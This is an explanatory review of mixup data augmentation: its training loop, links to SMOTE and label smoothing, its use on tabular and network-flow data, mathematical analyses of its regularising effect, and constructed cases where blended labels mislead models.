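# Mixup data augmentation: how it works, how it is adapted to tabular data, and whether it helps on unseen distributions

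## What mixup does, and the terms needed to follow the evidence

Mixup trains machine-learning models, mostly neural networks, on blends of training examples. It picks two examples at random, averages their inputs and their labels using the same weights, and trains the model on the result. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017) introduced the method in *mixup* and tried it on images, speech and a few small tabular datasets.

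Mixup is a form of data augmentation, which makes extra training examples from existing ones. Most augmentation alters a single example and keeps its label. For example, a photograph of a dog still shows a dog when flipped left to right. *A Survey of Mix-based Data Augmentation* (Cao, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) treats methods that combine several examples as a separate family, because the label has to change along with the input. Mixup averages examples, which doesn't require knowing, as flipping does, that left and right don't matter. People can therefore apply it to a table of numbers, where flipping has no obvious equivalent. Mixup does assume that a blend made of 70% of one example should get 70% of that example's label, and whether this is reasonable depends on the data.

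### Training on points and training on neighbourhoods

A supervised model is a function f that turns an input x into a prediction. A loss function ℓ scores the prediction against the true label y, and lower is better. Ideally one would pick the model with the lowest average loss over everything the world could produce, a quantity known as the expected risk:

R(f) = ∫ ℓ(f(x), y) dP(x, y)

P is the distribution that examples come from, and nobody knows it. Standard training therefore minimises the average loss over the n examples that somebody has collected:

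R_emp(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(x_i), y_i)

This is usually called empirical risk minimisation, or ERM. It treats P as if it consisted of n isolated points with nothing in between. Zhang and colleagues point out that a large network can make this average tiny by memorising the n answers, and that the formula doesn't constrain the network's output at any other input.

In 2000 Chapelle, Weston and colleagues, in *Vicinal Risk Minimization*, proposed to replace each isolated point with a small cloud of probability around it:

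R_vic(f) = (1/n) Σ ∫ ℓ(f(x), y_i) dP_{x_i}(x)

P_{x_i} describes the neighbourhood, or vicinity, of example i. The simplest choice is a Gaussian of width σ, which means adding random noise to each input and keeping its label. Chapelle and colleagues showed that, for a linear model with squared error, this is equivalent to ordinary training plus a penalty on large weights. The penalty is a form of regularisation, which is any change to training that discourages a model from fitting chance patterns in its training data.

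Setting σ to exactly zero gives ERM. If a straight line can separate two classes, then many lines do so without error, and all are equally good solutions under ERM. But as σ shrinks towards zero, the vicinal solution tends towards the line with the widest margin on both sides.

The cloud around an example does not have to be round. To train a digit recogniser that tolerates small rotations, one can stretch the cloud around each digit towards its rotated copies, but this requires knowing which directions preserve the label. Mixup instead uses a generic cloud, made up of the line segments that join the example to the other training examples. The label changes along each segment together with the input, whereas in the formula above every point in the cloud keeps the label y_i.

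### The training loop

For two examples (x_i, y_i) and (x_j, y_j) and a mixing weight λ between 0 and 1, the blend is

x̃ = λ·x_i + (1−λ)·x_j

ỹ = λ·y_i + (1−λ)·y_j

Each original label is a vector with one slot per class, holding a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. The blended label is then a soft label, one that spreads its weight over several classes. Training goes like this:

1. Take a batch of training examples, say 128 of them.
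2. Draw λ at random from the distribution Beta(α, α).
3. Shuffle a copy of the batch, so that every example faces a random partner.
4. Average the inputs of each pair with weights λ and 1−λ.
5. Average the labels with the same weights.
6. Compute the loss on the blended batch and take one gradient step, a small adjustment of the model's parameters in the direction that lowers the loss.

Each batch gets a new λ and a new shuffle. In the code that Zhang and colleagues published, all pairs in a batch share one λ. Shuffling a single batch to form pairs, instead of loading two batches, avoids reading the data twice. When both examples in a pair belong to the same class, mixing changes the input but not the label. After training, the model predicts on unmixed inputs.

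Mixup adds one setting, α, which controls how λ spreads between 0 and 1. The Beta(α, α) distribution is symmetric around 0.5, and its variance, 1/(4(2α+1)), determines how strongly a given α mixes.

| α | Standard deviation of λ | Pairs in which one example has over 90% of the weight | Pairs with λ between 0.3 and 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.42 | 67% | 13% |
| 1 | 0.29 | 20% | 40% |
| 8 | 0.12 | under 0.01% | 90% |

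At α = 0.2, most blends are one real example with a faint trace of another. At α = 1, every λ is equally likely. At α = 8, nearly all blends are close to half and half, and the model rarely trains on anything like an original example. As α approaches 0, λ is almost always close to 0 or 1, so the blend is practically one of its two parents, with that parent's label, and the method reduces to standard training. As α grows without limit, the model trains only on plain averages of pairs.

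A small example shows what the loss does with a soft label. Suppose that row (2, 10) belongs to class A and row (12, 60) to class B, and that λ comes out at 0.7. The blended row is (5, 25) and its target is (0.7, 0.3). Classifiers usually train with cross-entropy, which multiplies each target weight by the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to that class, and adds up the results. If the model predicts (0.6, 0.4), the cost is

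−0.7·ln 0.6 − 0.3·ln 0.4 = 0.3576 + 0.2749 = 0.6325

The best possible prediction is (0.7, 0.3) itself, and it still has a loss of 0.6109. A confident prediction of (0.99, 0.01) has a loss of 1.3886, even though it favors the class with the larger share. So the training loss under mixup can't reach zero, and one can't compare it directly with the training loss of a model trained without mixup. For pairs from two different classes at α = 1, the lowest possible loss averages 0.5.

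The same sum also equals 0.7 times the ordinary loss for answer A plus 0.3 times the ordinary loss for answer B, both computed on the same blended input. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Mixup Augmentations and Beyond*, call this form mixup cross-entropy. With it, a programmer can leave the labels as they are and weight the two losses instead of blending the labels.

### Two older ideas

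Interpolating between examples predates mixup by fifteen years. Chawla, Bowyer and colleagues (2002), in *SMOTE*, wanted to train classifiers on data in which one class is rare, such as mammograms where perhaps 2% of the pixels are abnormal. A model that always answers "normal" is then right 98% of the time and useless. Simply copying the rare examples has a drawback: a decision tree responds by drawing ever smaller regions around the copies. SMOTE creates new rare examples instead. It takes a rare example x_i, picks one of its five nearest neighbours x_j from the same class, and places a new point at a random position on the segment between them:

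x_new = x_i + λ·(x_j − x_i), with λ uniform between 0 and 1

This is geometrically the same as mixup's formula for the inputs. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, 2026) breaks the rule into six choices, including which example to use as the partner, where on the segment to place the new point, and whether to generate points once before training or repeatedly during it. Unlike SMOTE, mixup pairs any two examples regardless of distance or class and makes new blends for every batch. It also has to blend labels, which SMOTE doesn't need to do because the two examples it combines share a class.

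SMOTE also has a different purpose, which is to raise the share of the rare class. Mixup leaves that share unchanged. In a table with 1% attacks, about 98% of random pairs contain two harmless rows, about 2% contain one harmless row and one attack, and one pair in 10,000 contains two attacks. Averaged over all blends, the label weight on "attack" is still 1%.

Soft labels have a separate origin. Szegedy, Vanhoucke and colleagues, in *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015), worried that cross-entropy with hard labels makes a network too sure of itself. The push on the score of a class is the predicted probability minus the target, so with a target of 1 the push never quite stops: no finite score yields a probability of exactly 1. Their remedy, label smoothing, moves a fraction ε of the label's weight from the correct class to a uniform spread over all K classes:

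new label = (1−ε)·(old label) + ε/K in every slot

With two classes and ε = 0.1, the label (1, 0) becomes (0.95, 0.05). The input stays untouched, and every example of a class gets the same softened label. In mixup the softness depends on which partner the example met and on λ. (*MaxSup* (2025) states the same smoothing rule but writes α for the fraction, which has nothing to do with mixup's α.)

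Around the same time, Tokozume and colleagues developed a method very similar to mixup, called Between-Class learning, which blends pairs of sounds using a λ drawn from a uniform distribution.

### Tables, flow records and packet sequences

An image is a grid of pixels that all measure the same thing. Tabular data come in rows and columns, and the columns differ in meaning, unit and type. A hospital table, for example, might hold age in years, blood pressure in millimetres of mercury, and the name of a ward.

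Network traffic can also take this form. *Specification of the IP Flow Information Export (IPFIX) Protocol* (Claise, Trammell and Aitken, 2013), the internet standard for exporting traffic summaries, defines a flow as a set of packets that pass an observation point during some time interval and share certain properties. Traditionally, these properties are the "5-tuple" of source and destination addresses, source and destination ports, and transport protocol. A flow record is a table row describing one flow, such as "4.2 seconds, TCP, destination port 443, 38 packets, 21,500 bytes".

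*Network Intrusion Datasets* (Goldschmidt and Chudá, 2025) surveys 89 public datasets for detecting network attacks and lists eleven columns that most flow tables share. Averaging makes some sense for durations, packet counts and byte counts, which are quantities, but not for addresses, ports and protocol numbers, which are identifiers. Beyond these shared columns, the datasets differ widely. Some have 10 to 15 columns and others have more than 100, which makes it awkward to train a model on one dataset and test it on another.

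A packet sequence lists the sizes, directions or arrival gaps of a connection's packets in order, such as +500, −1,400, −1,400, +60, where a plus marks outgoing bytes. The matching flow record would contain only "4 packets, 3,360 bytes". Li, Meng and colleagues (2026) note in *The Colossus with Feet of Clay* that sequences preserve finer structure but require choices about length, padding and alignment. Those choices matter for mixup because it averages two sequences position by position, the first packet with the first packet and so on, whether or not the packets play comparable roles.

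### When the test data come from somewhere else

Test data are in-distribution if they come from the same source as the training data, such as records of patients a hospital held out of its training set. They are out-of-distribution (OOD) if they come from a different source, such as another hospital. Goldschmidt and Chudá argue that intrusion detection rarely involves in-distribution data, because people change networks by connecting new devices, attackers adapt, and each network has its own users, layout and provider.

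A source of this kind is called a domain, though the term is used loosely. The thesis *Robustness, Evaluation and Adaptation of Machine Learning Models in the Wild* (2023) gives fonts, speakers and writers as examples and describes the term as overloaded. In benchmarks, a domain is usually a labelled source of data, so traffic captured at two universities counts as two domains.

"Different source" covers several kinds of change. One is covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes while the relation between input and label, P(y|x), stays the same. A lender that trains a model mostly on young applicants and then uses it on older ones faces covariate shift if people with the same recorded details default at the same rate in both groups.

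In label shift, the class frequencies P(y) change while the distribution of examples within each class, P(x|y), stays the same. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) gives the example of hospitals that have different rates of a disease but see the same symptoms from it. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) calls label shift the reasonable assumption when the label causes the input, as diseases cause symptoms.

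Label shift can change the right answer for a given input. Suppose a symptom occurs in 90% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones. If 10% of patients have the disease, half of those with the symptom are sick, but if 1% have it, only about 8% of those with the symptom are.

If P(y|x) changes for some other reason, the change is usually called concept shift. Goldschmidt and Chudá, however, use "label shift" for behaviour whose label changes from benign to malicious over time, which most of the literature would call concept shift. Real changes also combine several kinds of shift, and a remedy designed for only one of them may then fail.

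Some changes in network traffic resemble covariate shift but may not meet its strict definition. Li and colleagues study the move to a key exchange that combines the current method with one designed to resist quantum computers. The move enlarges the key material in a browser's opening message from 32 to 1,216 bytes, so a visit to a given website produces different packets while its label stays the same. This is covariate shift only if a given pattern of packets points to the same website, with the same probability, before and after the change, which isn't guaranteed when packet sizes change.

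The last term, spurious correlation, means a link between a feature and the label that holds in the training data but not in general. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024) describes such links as coincidental or due to some outside variable. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), some exist in the world and others come from how people sampled the data, as when a signature in an image happens to go with the label "waterbird" or "landbird". The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) reports that models trained by ERM often rely on such features.

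Flow tables are prone to this problem. If a laboratory launches all its attacks from one machine, the source address predicts the label perfectly in that table but not in other data. Mixup blends the address column in the same proportion as the label, so the address predicts the label just as well after blending.

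## Mathematical analysis: what the mixup loss rewards

Mixup changes the training data, but we can also treat it as a change to the loss. Averaged over all blends, the mixup loss equals the ordinary training loss plus extra terms, and these terms show which models mixup favours.

### The same loss with unmixed labels

Take two classes with labels 0 and 1, and let f(x) be the model's score for an input, so that its predicted probability of class 1 is p = 1/(1 + e^(−f(x))). Cross-entropy is then

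ℓ(f(x), y) = log(1 + e^f(x)) − y·f(x)

This is linear in the label y, which is why the loss on a blend x̃ splits into the two weighted losses of mixup cross-entropy:

λ·ℓ(f(x̃), y_i) + (1−λ)·ℓ(f(x̃), y_j)

Now average over all pairs. Every pair turns up in both orders and Beta(α, α) is symmetric, so swapping i with j and λ with 1−λ turns the second term into the first. The mixup loss is therefore the average of 2λ·ℓ(f(x̃), y_i). The factor 2λ can move into the distribution of λ, because multiplying the density of Beta(α, α) by 2λ gives exactly the density of Beta(α+1, α). Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *How Does Mixup Help With Robustness and Generalization?*, reach the same result by a slightly different route:

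L_mix = average of ℓ(f(λ·x_i + (1−λ)·r), y_i), with λ from Beta(α+1, α)

Here r is the input of a random training example, whose label is no longer used. Mixup is equivalent to keeping each example's own label and moving its input towards other training inputs. The mean of λ is now (α+1)/(2α+1), which is 2/3 at α = 1, so inputs move a third of the way to r on average.

In this form of the loss, a blend that was labelled 70% A and 30% B is labelled A 70% of the time and B the other 30%, so the best prediction for it is still 70% A and 30% B. The same rewriting works for squared error, up to a constant that doesn't depend on the model.

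### Shrinkage towards the mean, plus noise

Carratino, Cissé and colleagues (2020), in *On Mixup Regularization*, split the loss differently. They keep the mixed labels and assign each blend to whichever parent has the larger share, so that λ runs from 1/2 to 1. Write m for the mean of this λ, and x̄ and ȳ for the average input and label in the training set. Every blend then has the form

mixed input = x̄ + m·(x_i − x̄) + δ

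mixed label = ȳ + m·(y_i − ȳ) + ε

where δ and ε are random and average to zero. Mixup pulls each example towards the centre of the data and then adds noise.

This form and the previous one describe the same loss, but their mean shares differ because one assigns each blend to the parent that supplies the label and the other assigns it to the parent with the larger share.

| α | Mean λ with unmixed labels | Mean λ for the larger share (m) |
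|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| 8 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

Mixup pulls each label towards the average label, which is a kind of label smoothing. With two equally common classes and α = 1, the label (1, 0) becomes (0.875, 0.125) on average, the same as in ordinary label smoothing with ε = 0.25. When one class is more common, the two methods differ, because mixup smooths towards the class frequencies and ordinary label smoothing towards a uniform distribution. If 1% of the rows in a table are attacks, an attack's label becomes about 75% "attack" on average, while a harmless row's label stays 99.75% "harmless".

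The input noise has a definite shape. Its covariance matrix is

s²·(x_i − x̄)(x_i − x̄)ᵀ + (s² + (1−m)²)·Σ

where s² is the variance of λ and Σ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs. At α = 1 the two coefficients are 1/48 and 1/12. The Gaussian noise of vicinal risk minimisation is equally wide in all directions, whereas this noise is wide where the data vary and absent where they don't. If two columns of a table always rise and fall together, the noise moves them together too. The label noise ε depends on the same partner and the same λ as δ, so an input that drifts towards another class takes its label along. Carratino and colleagues single out this link between the two as what distinguishes mixup from other methods that add noise.

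If a model has learned from shrunken examples, it makes sense to shrink the test inputs as well and stretch the outputs back. Carratino and colleagues tested this on ImageNet, a large photograph-classification benchmark. At α = 0.5, accuracy rose only from 77.66% to 77.80%, but the cross-entropy fell from 0.948 to 0.885, and the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy fell from 7.1 to 2.8 percentage points. At α = 0.25, that gap grew slightly. The same correction made models from standard training worse, which is some evidence that the shrinkage is more than an algebraic device. The derivation assumes that test data come from the training distribution, and on artificially corrupted photographs the correction reduced accuracy at α = 0.5 from 47.6% to 47.2%.

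### Expanding the loss to second order

To see what the movement of the inputs does to the model, return to the form with unmixed labels and write each blend as a step away from its own example: x_i + a·(r − x_i), with a = 1−λ. If a is small, a Taylor expansion in a gives the approximation of Zhang, Deng and colleagues:

L_mix ≈ L_ERM + R1 + R2 + R3

R1 = E[a] · average of (p_i − y_i) · ∇f(x_i)·(x̄ − x_i)

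R2 = ½E[a²] · average of p_i(1−p_i) · [∇f(x_i)·(r − x_i)]²

R3 = ½E[a²] · average of (p_i − y_i) · (r − x_i)ᵀ∇²f(x_i)(r − x_i)

L_ERM is the ordinary training loss, and p_i is the prediction for the i-th example. The gradient ∇f measures how steeply the score changes with each input, and ∇²f measures how the score curves. At α = 1, E[a] is 1/3 and E[a²] is 1/6.

When people say that mixup smooths a model, they usually mean the penalty R2. It grows with the square of the change in score along the line from one training input to another, and it can't be negative. Its factor p(1−p) is 0.25 when the predicted probability is 50% and about 0.01 when it is 99%, so R2 penalizes steepness most near the boundary between classes. It doesn't penalize a gradient in a direction in which no two training inputs differ. So if two columns always move together in the training data, R2 doesn't limit how much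 the score could change when they move separately.

R1 multiplies the prediction error by the change in score towards the centre of the data. For an example of class 1 with a prediction of 0.8, the error is −0.2. If the score falls towards the centre, the product is positive, and a less steep fall lowers the loss. If the score rises, the product is negative, and a steeper rise lowers the loss.

R3 depends on the model's curvature. It is zero for linear models and zero almost everywhere for networks built from ReLU units, which compute max(0, z) and so produce piecewise linear functions. Carratino and colleagues trained a small image network directly on their own version of the approximation, but dropped the corresponding term because it made training unstable. The network's loss and accuracy still closely followed those of real mixup.

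### Where the terms cancel

Mixup does not always flatten a model. For example, in linear regression with squared error, the second-order expansion is exact, and R1 and R2 change the slope in opposite directions. Shrinking the inputs without changing the labels makes the best-fitting line steeper, while noise in the inputs makes it flatter. The two effects balance exactly at the ordinary least-squares solution.

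Carratino and colleagues had already shown that mixup has no effect on linear least squares. Hanselle, Margraf and colleagues (2026), in *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning*, give a short proof. Let r_i be the model's error on example i. Because both the model and the blending are linear, the error on a blend is the blend of the errors, λ·r_i + (1−λ)·r_j. Squaring and averaging gives

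L_mix = (1 − 2c)·L_ERM + 2c·(average error)², with c = E[λ(1−λ)]

At α = 1, c is 1/6, so the first part is the ordinary loss multiplied by 2/3. A linear regression with an intercept has an average error of zero at its optimum, so the second part vanishes there and the same coefficients minimize both losses. Mixup does change the result when combined with Gaussian input noise, because it reduces the loss on the data but not the noise penalty. At α = 1, this is equivalent to making the noise penalty 1.5 times as strong.

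Carratino and colleagues' expansion around the shrunken points shows the same fact in general. Its main term penalises the distance between the model's gradient and a target slope J, whereas a plain smoothness penalty would penalise the gradient's distance from zero. For squared error, J is the slope from regressing the label noise on the input noise. Mixup therefore pulls the model's local slope towards a linear trend in the data, which may be steeper or flatter than the slope the model would otherwise have.

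### A logistic model at two points

Exact cancellation depends on using squared error and a straight-line model. Hanselle and colleagues use a tiny dataset to show how it fails under cross-entropy. The dataset has four observations at x = −1, one of them positive, and four at x = 1, three of them positive. The model is p(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−(b + wx))). Standard training matches the observed frequencies of 1/4 and 3/4 exactly, with b = 0 and slope w = log 3 ≈ 1.099.

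Now apply mixup with α = 1. Half of the pairs have the same x, so their inputs stay where they are and their labels still average 1/4 or 3/4. The other half combine −1 with 1, and their blends spread evenly over the interval between. A blend at x = 0.5 is 75% the right-hand point and 25% the left-hand one, so its average label is

0.75·0.75 + 0.25·0.25 = 0.625

The model from standard training predicts 0.634 there. Its S-shaped curve lies above the straight line of mixed labels between 0 and 1, and below it between −1 and 0. Reducing the slope brings both sides closer to the line but slightly worsens the fit at the two original points.

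Hanselle and colleagues prove only that log 3 is no longer the best slope. Solving for the minimum numerically gives a slope of about 1.087, which is 1% lower and reduces the prediction at x = 1 from 75% to 74.8%. Mixup therefore flattens this model only slightly, because the two opposing effects nearly cancel.

The example also shows that the second-order expansion can get the direction of the effect wrong. At slope log 3, the exact mixup loss rises with the slope at a rate of 0.0016, which favours a flatter model. The expansion around the original points gives a rate of −0.019 (−0.069 from R1 and +0.050 from R2), which would favour a steeper one. Expanding around the shrunken points gives almost exactly zero. The expansion assumes small steps, but a blend here can lie anywhere between the two ends of the dataset.

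Zhang, Deng and colleagues found that the approximate and exact losses stay close while training a logistic model and a two-layer network on a toy dataset of two interlocking half-moons. But an approximation can be close to the exact loss and still give the wrong sign for a small net effect.

Squared error doesn't guarantee cancellation either when the model is curved. Hanselle and colleagues show this for a parabola, where a blend of two points on the curve lies off it. The next section covers blends with misleading labels.

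### Resistance to small attacks

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to raise the model's loss. Zhang, Deng and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the approximate mixup loss is at least as large as a similar approximation of the loss on adversarial examples. When this holds, a model with a low mixup loss also has a low loss on adversarial examples.

The argument rests mainly on R1. Suppose that the inputs average to zero and that the score satisfies f(x) = ∇f(x)·x, as it does for a linear model without an intercept. If the model classifies every training example correctly, every contribution to R1 is positive, and

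R1 = E[a] · average of |p_i − y_i| · ‖∇f(x_i)‖ · ‖x_i‖ · |cos_i|

where cos_i is the cosine of the angle between the gradient and the input. To first order, an attack that moves x_i by a distance η raises its loss by η·|p_i − y_i|·‖∇f(x_i)‖. The two expressions match when η equals E[a]·‖x_i‖·|cos_i|. R2 takes care of the second-order part in the same way.

The protected distance therefore depends on the angle. In the paper's experiment, which trained a network with two hidden layers on 100 synthetic points, the smallest cosine was 0.061, although several points had values above 0.8. At α = 1, cosines of 0.061 and 0.8 give protection against moves of roughly 2% and 27% of the input's length.

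The proof covers binary classification with logistic loss. For networks, it requires ReLU or max-pooling units and no bias terms (constants added inside a layer), because f(x) = ∇f(x)·x no longer holds with biases. This excludes most networks in use, which have biases, as well as transformers and networks with smooth activation functions. The proof also requires the model to classify every training example correctly, which is impossible when identical inputs carry different labels, as in the two-point example. According to the paper, mixup should protect only against small attacks, typically those that take a single gradient step.

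### MixupE and the sign of the first-order term

R1 can be negative early in training, when the network still misclassifies some examples. Zou, Verma and colleagues (2022) studied this in *MixupE*. They first extended the expansion beyond second order and showed that mixup affects the model's directional derivatives of every order (slope, curvature and so on) along the lines between training inputs. The error from cutting the series off early may not be small, as the two-point example shows.

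Computing all these terms explicitly would be slow, so they keep ordinary mixup and strengthen only the first-order term. For several classes, that term contains

q(x_i) = (p_i − y_i)ᵀ J_f(x_i) (x̄ − x_i)

where p_i and y_i are now vectors with one slot per class and J_f holds the gradients of all the class scores. When part of this expression is negative, mixup rewards a larger gradient. The authors measured the relevant coefficients in two residual networks, a common type of image classifier, and found negative values in the initial phase of training on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes.

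Their method, MixupE, adds a penalty on the absolute value of q, so that the first-order term can't reward steepness. To avoid computing gradients with respect to the inputs, it replaces q with

q̂(x_i) = (y_i − p_i)ᵀ f(x_i)

which needs only one extra pass of the unmixed example through the network. A new setting η determines the weight of the penalty. The replacement is exact if the inputs average to zero and J_f(x)·x = f(x), which again excludes networks with biases. For those it is a heuristic.

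Zou, Verma and colleagues call the reward for steepness unintended. The least-squares case is a reason for caution about that description, because there the first-order term offsets the noise penalty and keeps the solution unbiased. MixupE is probably better understood as a stronger regulariser than as a corrected version of mixup. This fits the paper's training curves, in which MixupE had a higher training loss than mixup but a lower test loss. Zou, Verma and colleagues report a gain of 0.8 percentage points over mixup on ImageNet, and they also tested the method on tabular data. Their bound on the test error covers only generalised linear models, which include linear and logistic regression.

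### Bounds on the gap between training and test error

A penalty is useful if it narrows the gap between the error on the training data and the error on new data from the same source. Zhang, Deng and colleagues derive a bound on this gap for generalised linear models. For logistic regression on centred inputs, their version of the mixup penalty is

½ · average of p_i(1−p_i) · E[(1−λ)²/λ²] · wᵀΣw

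where w holds the model's weights and wᵀΣw is the variance of its scores over the training data. They then show that, for all models in which a quantity of this kind stays below a limit γ, the gap is at most of the order of

max((γ/ρ)^¼, (γ/ρ)^½) · √(rank(Σ)/n)

plus a term that shrinks as n grows. The constant ρ describes the distribution of the inputs. The rank of Σ is the number of independent directions in which the inputs vary. A comparable bound for an ordinary penalty on the size of the weights contains the number of columns instead. For a table with 100 columns that are all combinations of 10 underlying quantities, this factor is about three times smaller under the mixup-style penalty.

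The bound holds for models that meet the limit, but the argument that mixup imposes that limit is weaker. The derivation of the penalty divides each mixed input by its own λ, on the ground that the scale of the data does not affect a generalised linear model. But λ changes from blend to blend, so no single set of weights can compensate for it. For squared error, the resulting formula gives a penalty that shrinks the weights, which contradicts the exact result that mixup leaves linear least squares unchanged. The expectation in the formula is also infinite for α ≤ 1, which includes many common settings. The bound describes what a penalty based on the data's covariance can achieve, but it is less clear that mixup applies such a penalty.

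The same paper extends the result to two-layer ReLU networks with squared error, but with mixing in the hidden layer. It gives no such bound for deep networks trained with ordinary mixup on their inputs.

### How mixup can help a network learn rare features

All of these analyses examine which model has the lowest mixup loss. Zou, Cao and colleagues (2023) argue in *The Benefits of Mixup for Feature Learning* that this misses part of mixup's effect. They trained two image networks on CIFAR-10 with different mixing weights for the inputs and the labels. In one variant, the inputs used a λ between 0.5 and 1 and the labels used 1.5 − λ, so an input with a 90% share received a label with a 60% share, and vice versa. In another, the two weights were independent random numbers, and in a third they were fixed at 0.7 and 0.8. All the variants clearly beat standard training, and some did as well as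 normal mixup or better. An explanation that requires the label to change linearly with the input can't account for these results.

Their alternative explanation is based on what a network learns first. They assume each example is made up of patches, like the regions of an image. One patch holds a feature that identifies the class. This is usually the class's common feature, but with a small probability ρ it is a rare one, as most cows in a set of photographs might be brown and a few black. Some of the other patches hold faint copies of common features from either class, and the rest are random noise.

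Standard training then goes through two phases:

1. The network picks up the common features quickly, because nearly every example contains one.
2. It still has to fit the examples with rare features. It can learn the rare feature, which few examples share, or memorise the noise in each of those examples. In this model memorising is faster.

With n = 10,000 training examples, the paper's assumptions imply that about 10 have rare features and that noise grows about ten times as fast as the rare feature in the network's weights (both figures ignore constant factors). The training error reaches zero because the network memorises noise, which doesn't help on new data. On a new example with a rare feature, the network can use only the faint copies of common features, which point to the wrong class about half the time. The proof shows that the test error is at least ρ/2.01 throughout training.

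Mixup changes the second phase. When it blends a common-feature example with a rare-feature example of the same class, the two features sometimes land in the same patch, as λ·(common) + (1−λ)·(rare). A gradient step that strengthens the network's response to the common feature then also strengthens its response to the rare one. The network therefore learns the rare feature while it is quickly learning the common one, and the authors prove that the test error is close to zero at some point during training.

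The theorem guarantees a good network at some point in training, but not necessarily at the end. The benefit arises early, which suggests switching mixup off partway. On CIFAR-10 without other augmentation, Zou, Cao and colleagues found that a residual network did substantially better when they switched mixup off after 125 of 200 rounds than when they kept it on throughout. With standard augmentation added, stopping mixup after 150 rounds beat full mixup on all four networks they tried, most clearly on the two simpler ones. This is hard to explain from the mixup loss alone, since these networks finish training on the ordinary loss.

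The proof covers a two-layer convolutional network with a quadratic activation function, trained with a fixed λ and with all n² pairs in every gradient step. Practical networks are deeper, use other activation functions, and train on small batches with a random λ. The proof also assumes image-like data, where a feature can appear in any patch, and a network that applies the same weights to every patch. The columns of a table have fixed positions and different meanings, so the theorem gives no direct reason to expect the same benefit on tabular data.

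## Constructed cases in which mixing misleads the model

Suppose the true rule is y = x². The inputs −1 and 1 both have target 1, so mixing them in equal parts gives x = 0 with target 1, but the true value at 0 is 0. For this rule, the target of a blend of a and b is too high by

λ(1−λ)·(a − b)²

The error grows with the square of the distance between the two parents, so it can reach 1 when they are 2 apart but only 0.01 when they are 0.2 apart.

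Hanselle and colleagues take three points on this curve, (−1, 1), (0, 0) and (1, 1), and fit the model b + w·x² with squared error. Standard training fits all three exactly, with b = 0 and w = 1. Under mixup with α = 1, the blended targets lie above the curve by 2/9 on average, and the best fit becomes b ≈ 0.35 and w ≈ 0.70. The model then predicts 0.35 at x = 0 and 1.06 at x = ±1, so it misses all three training points.

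How much this matters in practice depends on how often blends land where the data contradict their labels.

### One class between two parts of another

Classification has the same problem when one class lies between two groups of another. Body temperatures of 34 °C and 40 °C both indicate illness, but mixup can average them to 37 °C, a healthy temperature, and label the result "ill".

Chidambaram, Wang and colleagues (2021) give an example with three points on a line in *Towards Understanding the Data Dependency of Mixup-Style Training*. Points 0 and 2 belong to class A, and point 1 belongs to class B. If α is very large, nearly all blends are half and half, so blends of 0 and 2 land almost exactly on 1 but carry the label A. Of the nine ordered pairs, two produce these blends, and only one combines point 1 with itself and keeps the correct label. The best smooth model therefore gives class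 A a probability of about 2/3 at point 1 and misclassifies it.

A two-layer network with 512 hidden units, trained on these points, gave point 1 a class A probability of 0.156 at α = 1, 0.603 at α = 32 and 0.650 at α = 128. It classified all three points correctly at α = 1, because the blends of 0 and 2 then spread over the whole interval and few fall close to 1.

The failure also requires a model that can't change its output abruptly. A blend of 0 and 2 has zero probability of being exactly 1, so a function that could jump at a single point would fit both the blends and the data. Neural networks are continuous, and in practice their steepness is limited.

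Mixup can fail without an extreme α. It failed at α = 1 when Chidambaram and colleagues placed ten points on a line with alternating classes. With ten points, each point is paired with itself in only one of 100 pairs, and many more segments between other points pass over it. Standard training didn't fit this dataset perfectly either, so part of the error may come from the network rather than from mixup.

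The conflict disappears if no training example lies on a line segment between two other training examples, at least one of which belongs to a different class from it. Chidambaram and colleagues prove that, for a finite dataset meeting this condition, every function that minimizes the mixup loss within a sufficiently flexible class classifies all the training examples correctly and is continuous at each of them.

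With a single numeric column, the condition almost always fails if the classes overlap in range. Among 1,000 distinct values, about 250,000 pairs have the median between them. With several continuous columns, three examples almost never lie exactly on one line, though a blend that falls close to a real example can still mislead the model. Exact matches are more likely when the columns hold small whole numbers, such as packet counts. They are impossible when the parents differ on a yes/no column, because the blend has a fraction there.

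This failure does not seem to affect images. Chidambaram and colleagues trained an image network on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and the 100-class CIFAR-100 for 50 epochs, or passes through the data. Even at α = 1024, where practically every blend is a midpoint, accuracy on the unmixed training images stayed within 1% of standard training. They also measured the distance from the blends to training images from classes other than the two mixed, and the smallest was 11.4 on MNIST, 17.7 on CIFAR-10 and 12.9 on CIFAR-100. A conflict could occur only at a distance far below 1/L, where L is the fastest rate at which the network's output can change. L is large for deep networks, so 1/L is small.

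That check used one epoch of blends from a fifth of the data. It also left out the parents' own classes, so it would miss a blend labelled half A and half B that coincides with a real example of A.

Mixup doesn't always mislead the model on low-dimensional data. In the same paper, a network trained without mixup on two interlocking half-moons in the plane separated the classes almost entirely by the horizontal coordinate. Networks trained with mixup, at α = 1 and at α = 1024, learned boundaries that followed the curves.

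A practitioner can check for this failure by comparing the model's accuracy on the unmixed training examples with that of a model trained without mixup. The mixup loss alone isn't enough to detect the failure, because it stays above zero even when training succeeds. If accuracy is clearly lower with mixup, a smaller α is the obvious thing to try.

### Blends that resemble real examples

Guo, Mao and Zhang (2018), in *MixUp as Locally Linear Out-Of-Manifold Regularization*, had already described a broader version of the problem. A handwritten 1 mixed with a handwritten 5 can look like an 8, but its label is half "1" and half "5". They call this manifold intrusion, where the manifold is the set of all valid inputs.

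They assume that every valid input has exactly one correct class and that other inputs, such as two photographs laid over each other, have none. Mixup can therefore assign any label to an invalid input without contradicting the data. But if a blend of inputs from two classes is a valid input, its soft label conflicts with its one correct class. No model can fit both, so the model underfits.

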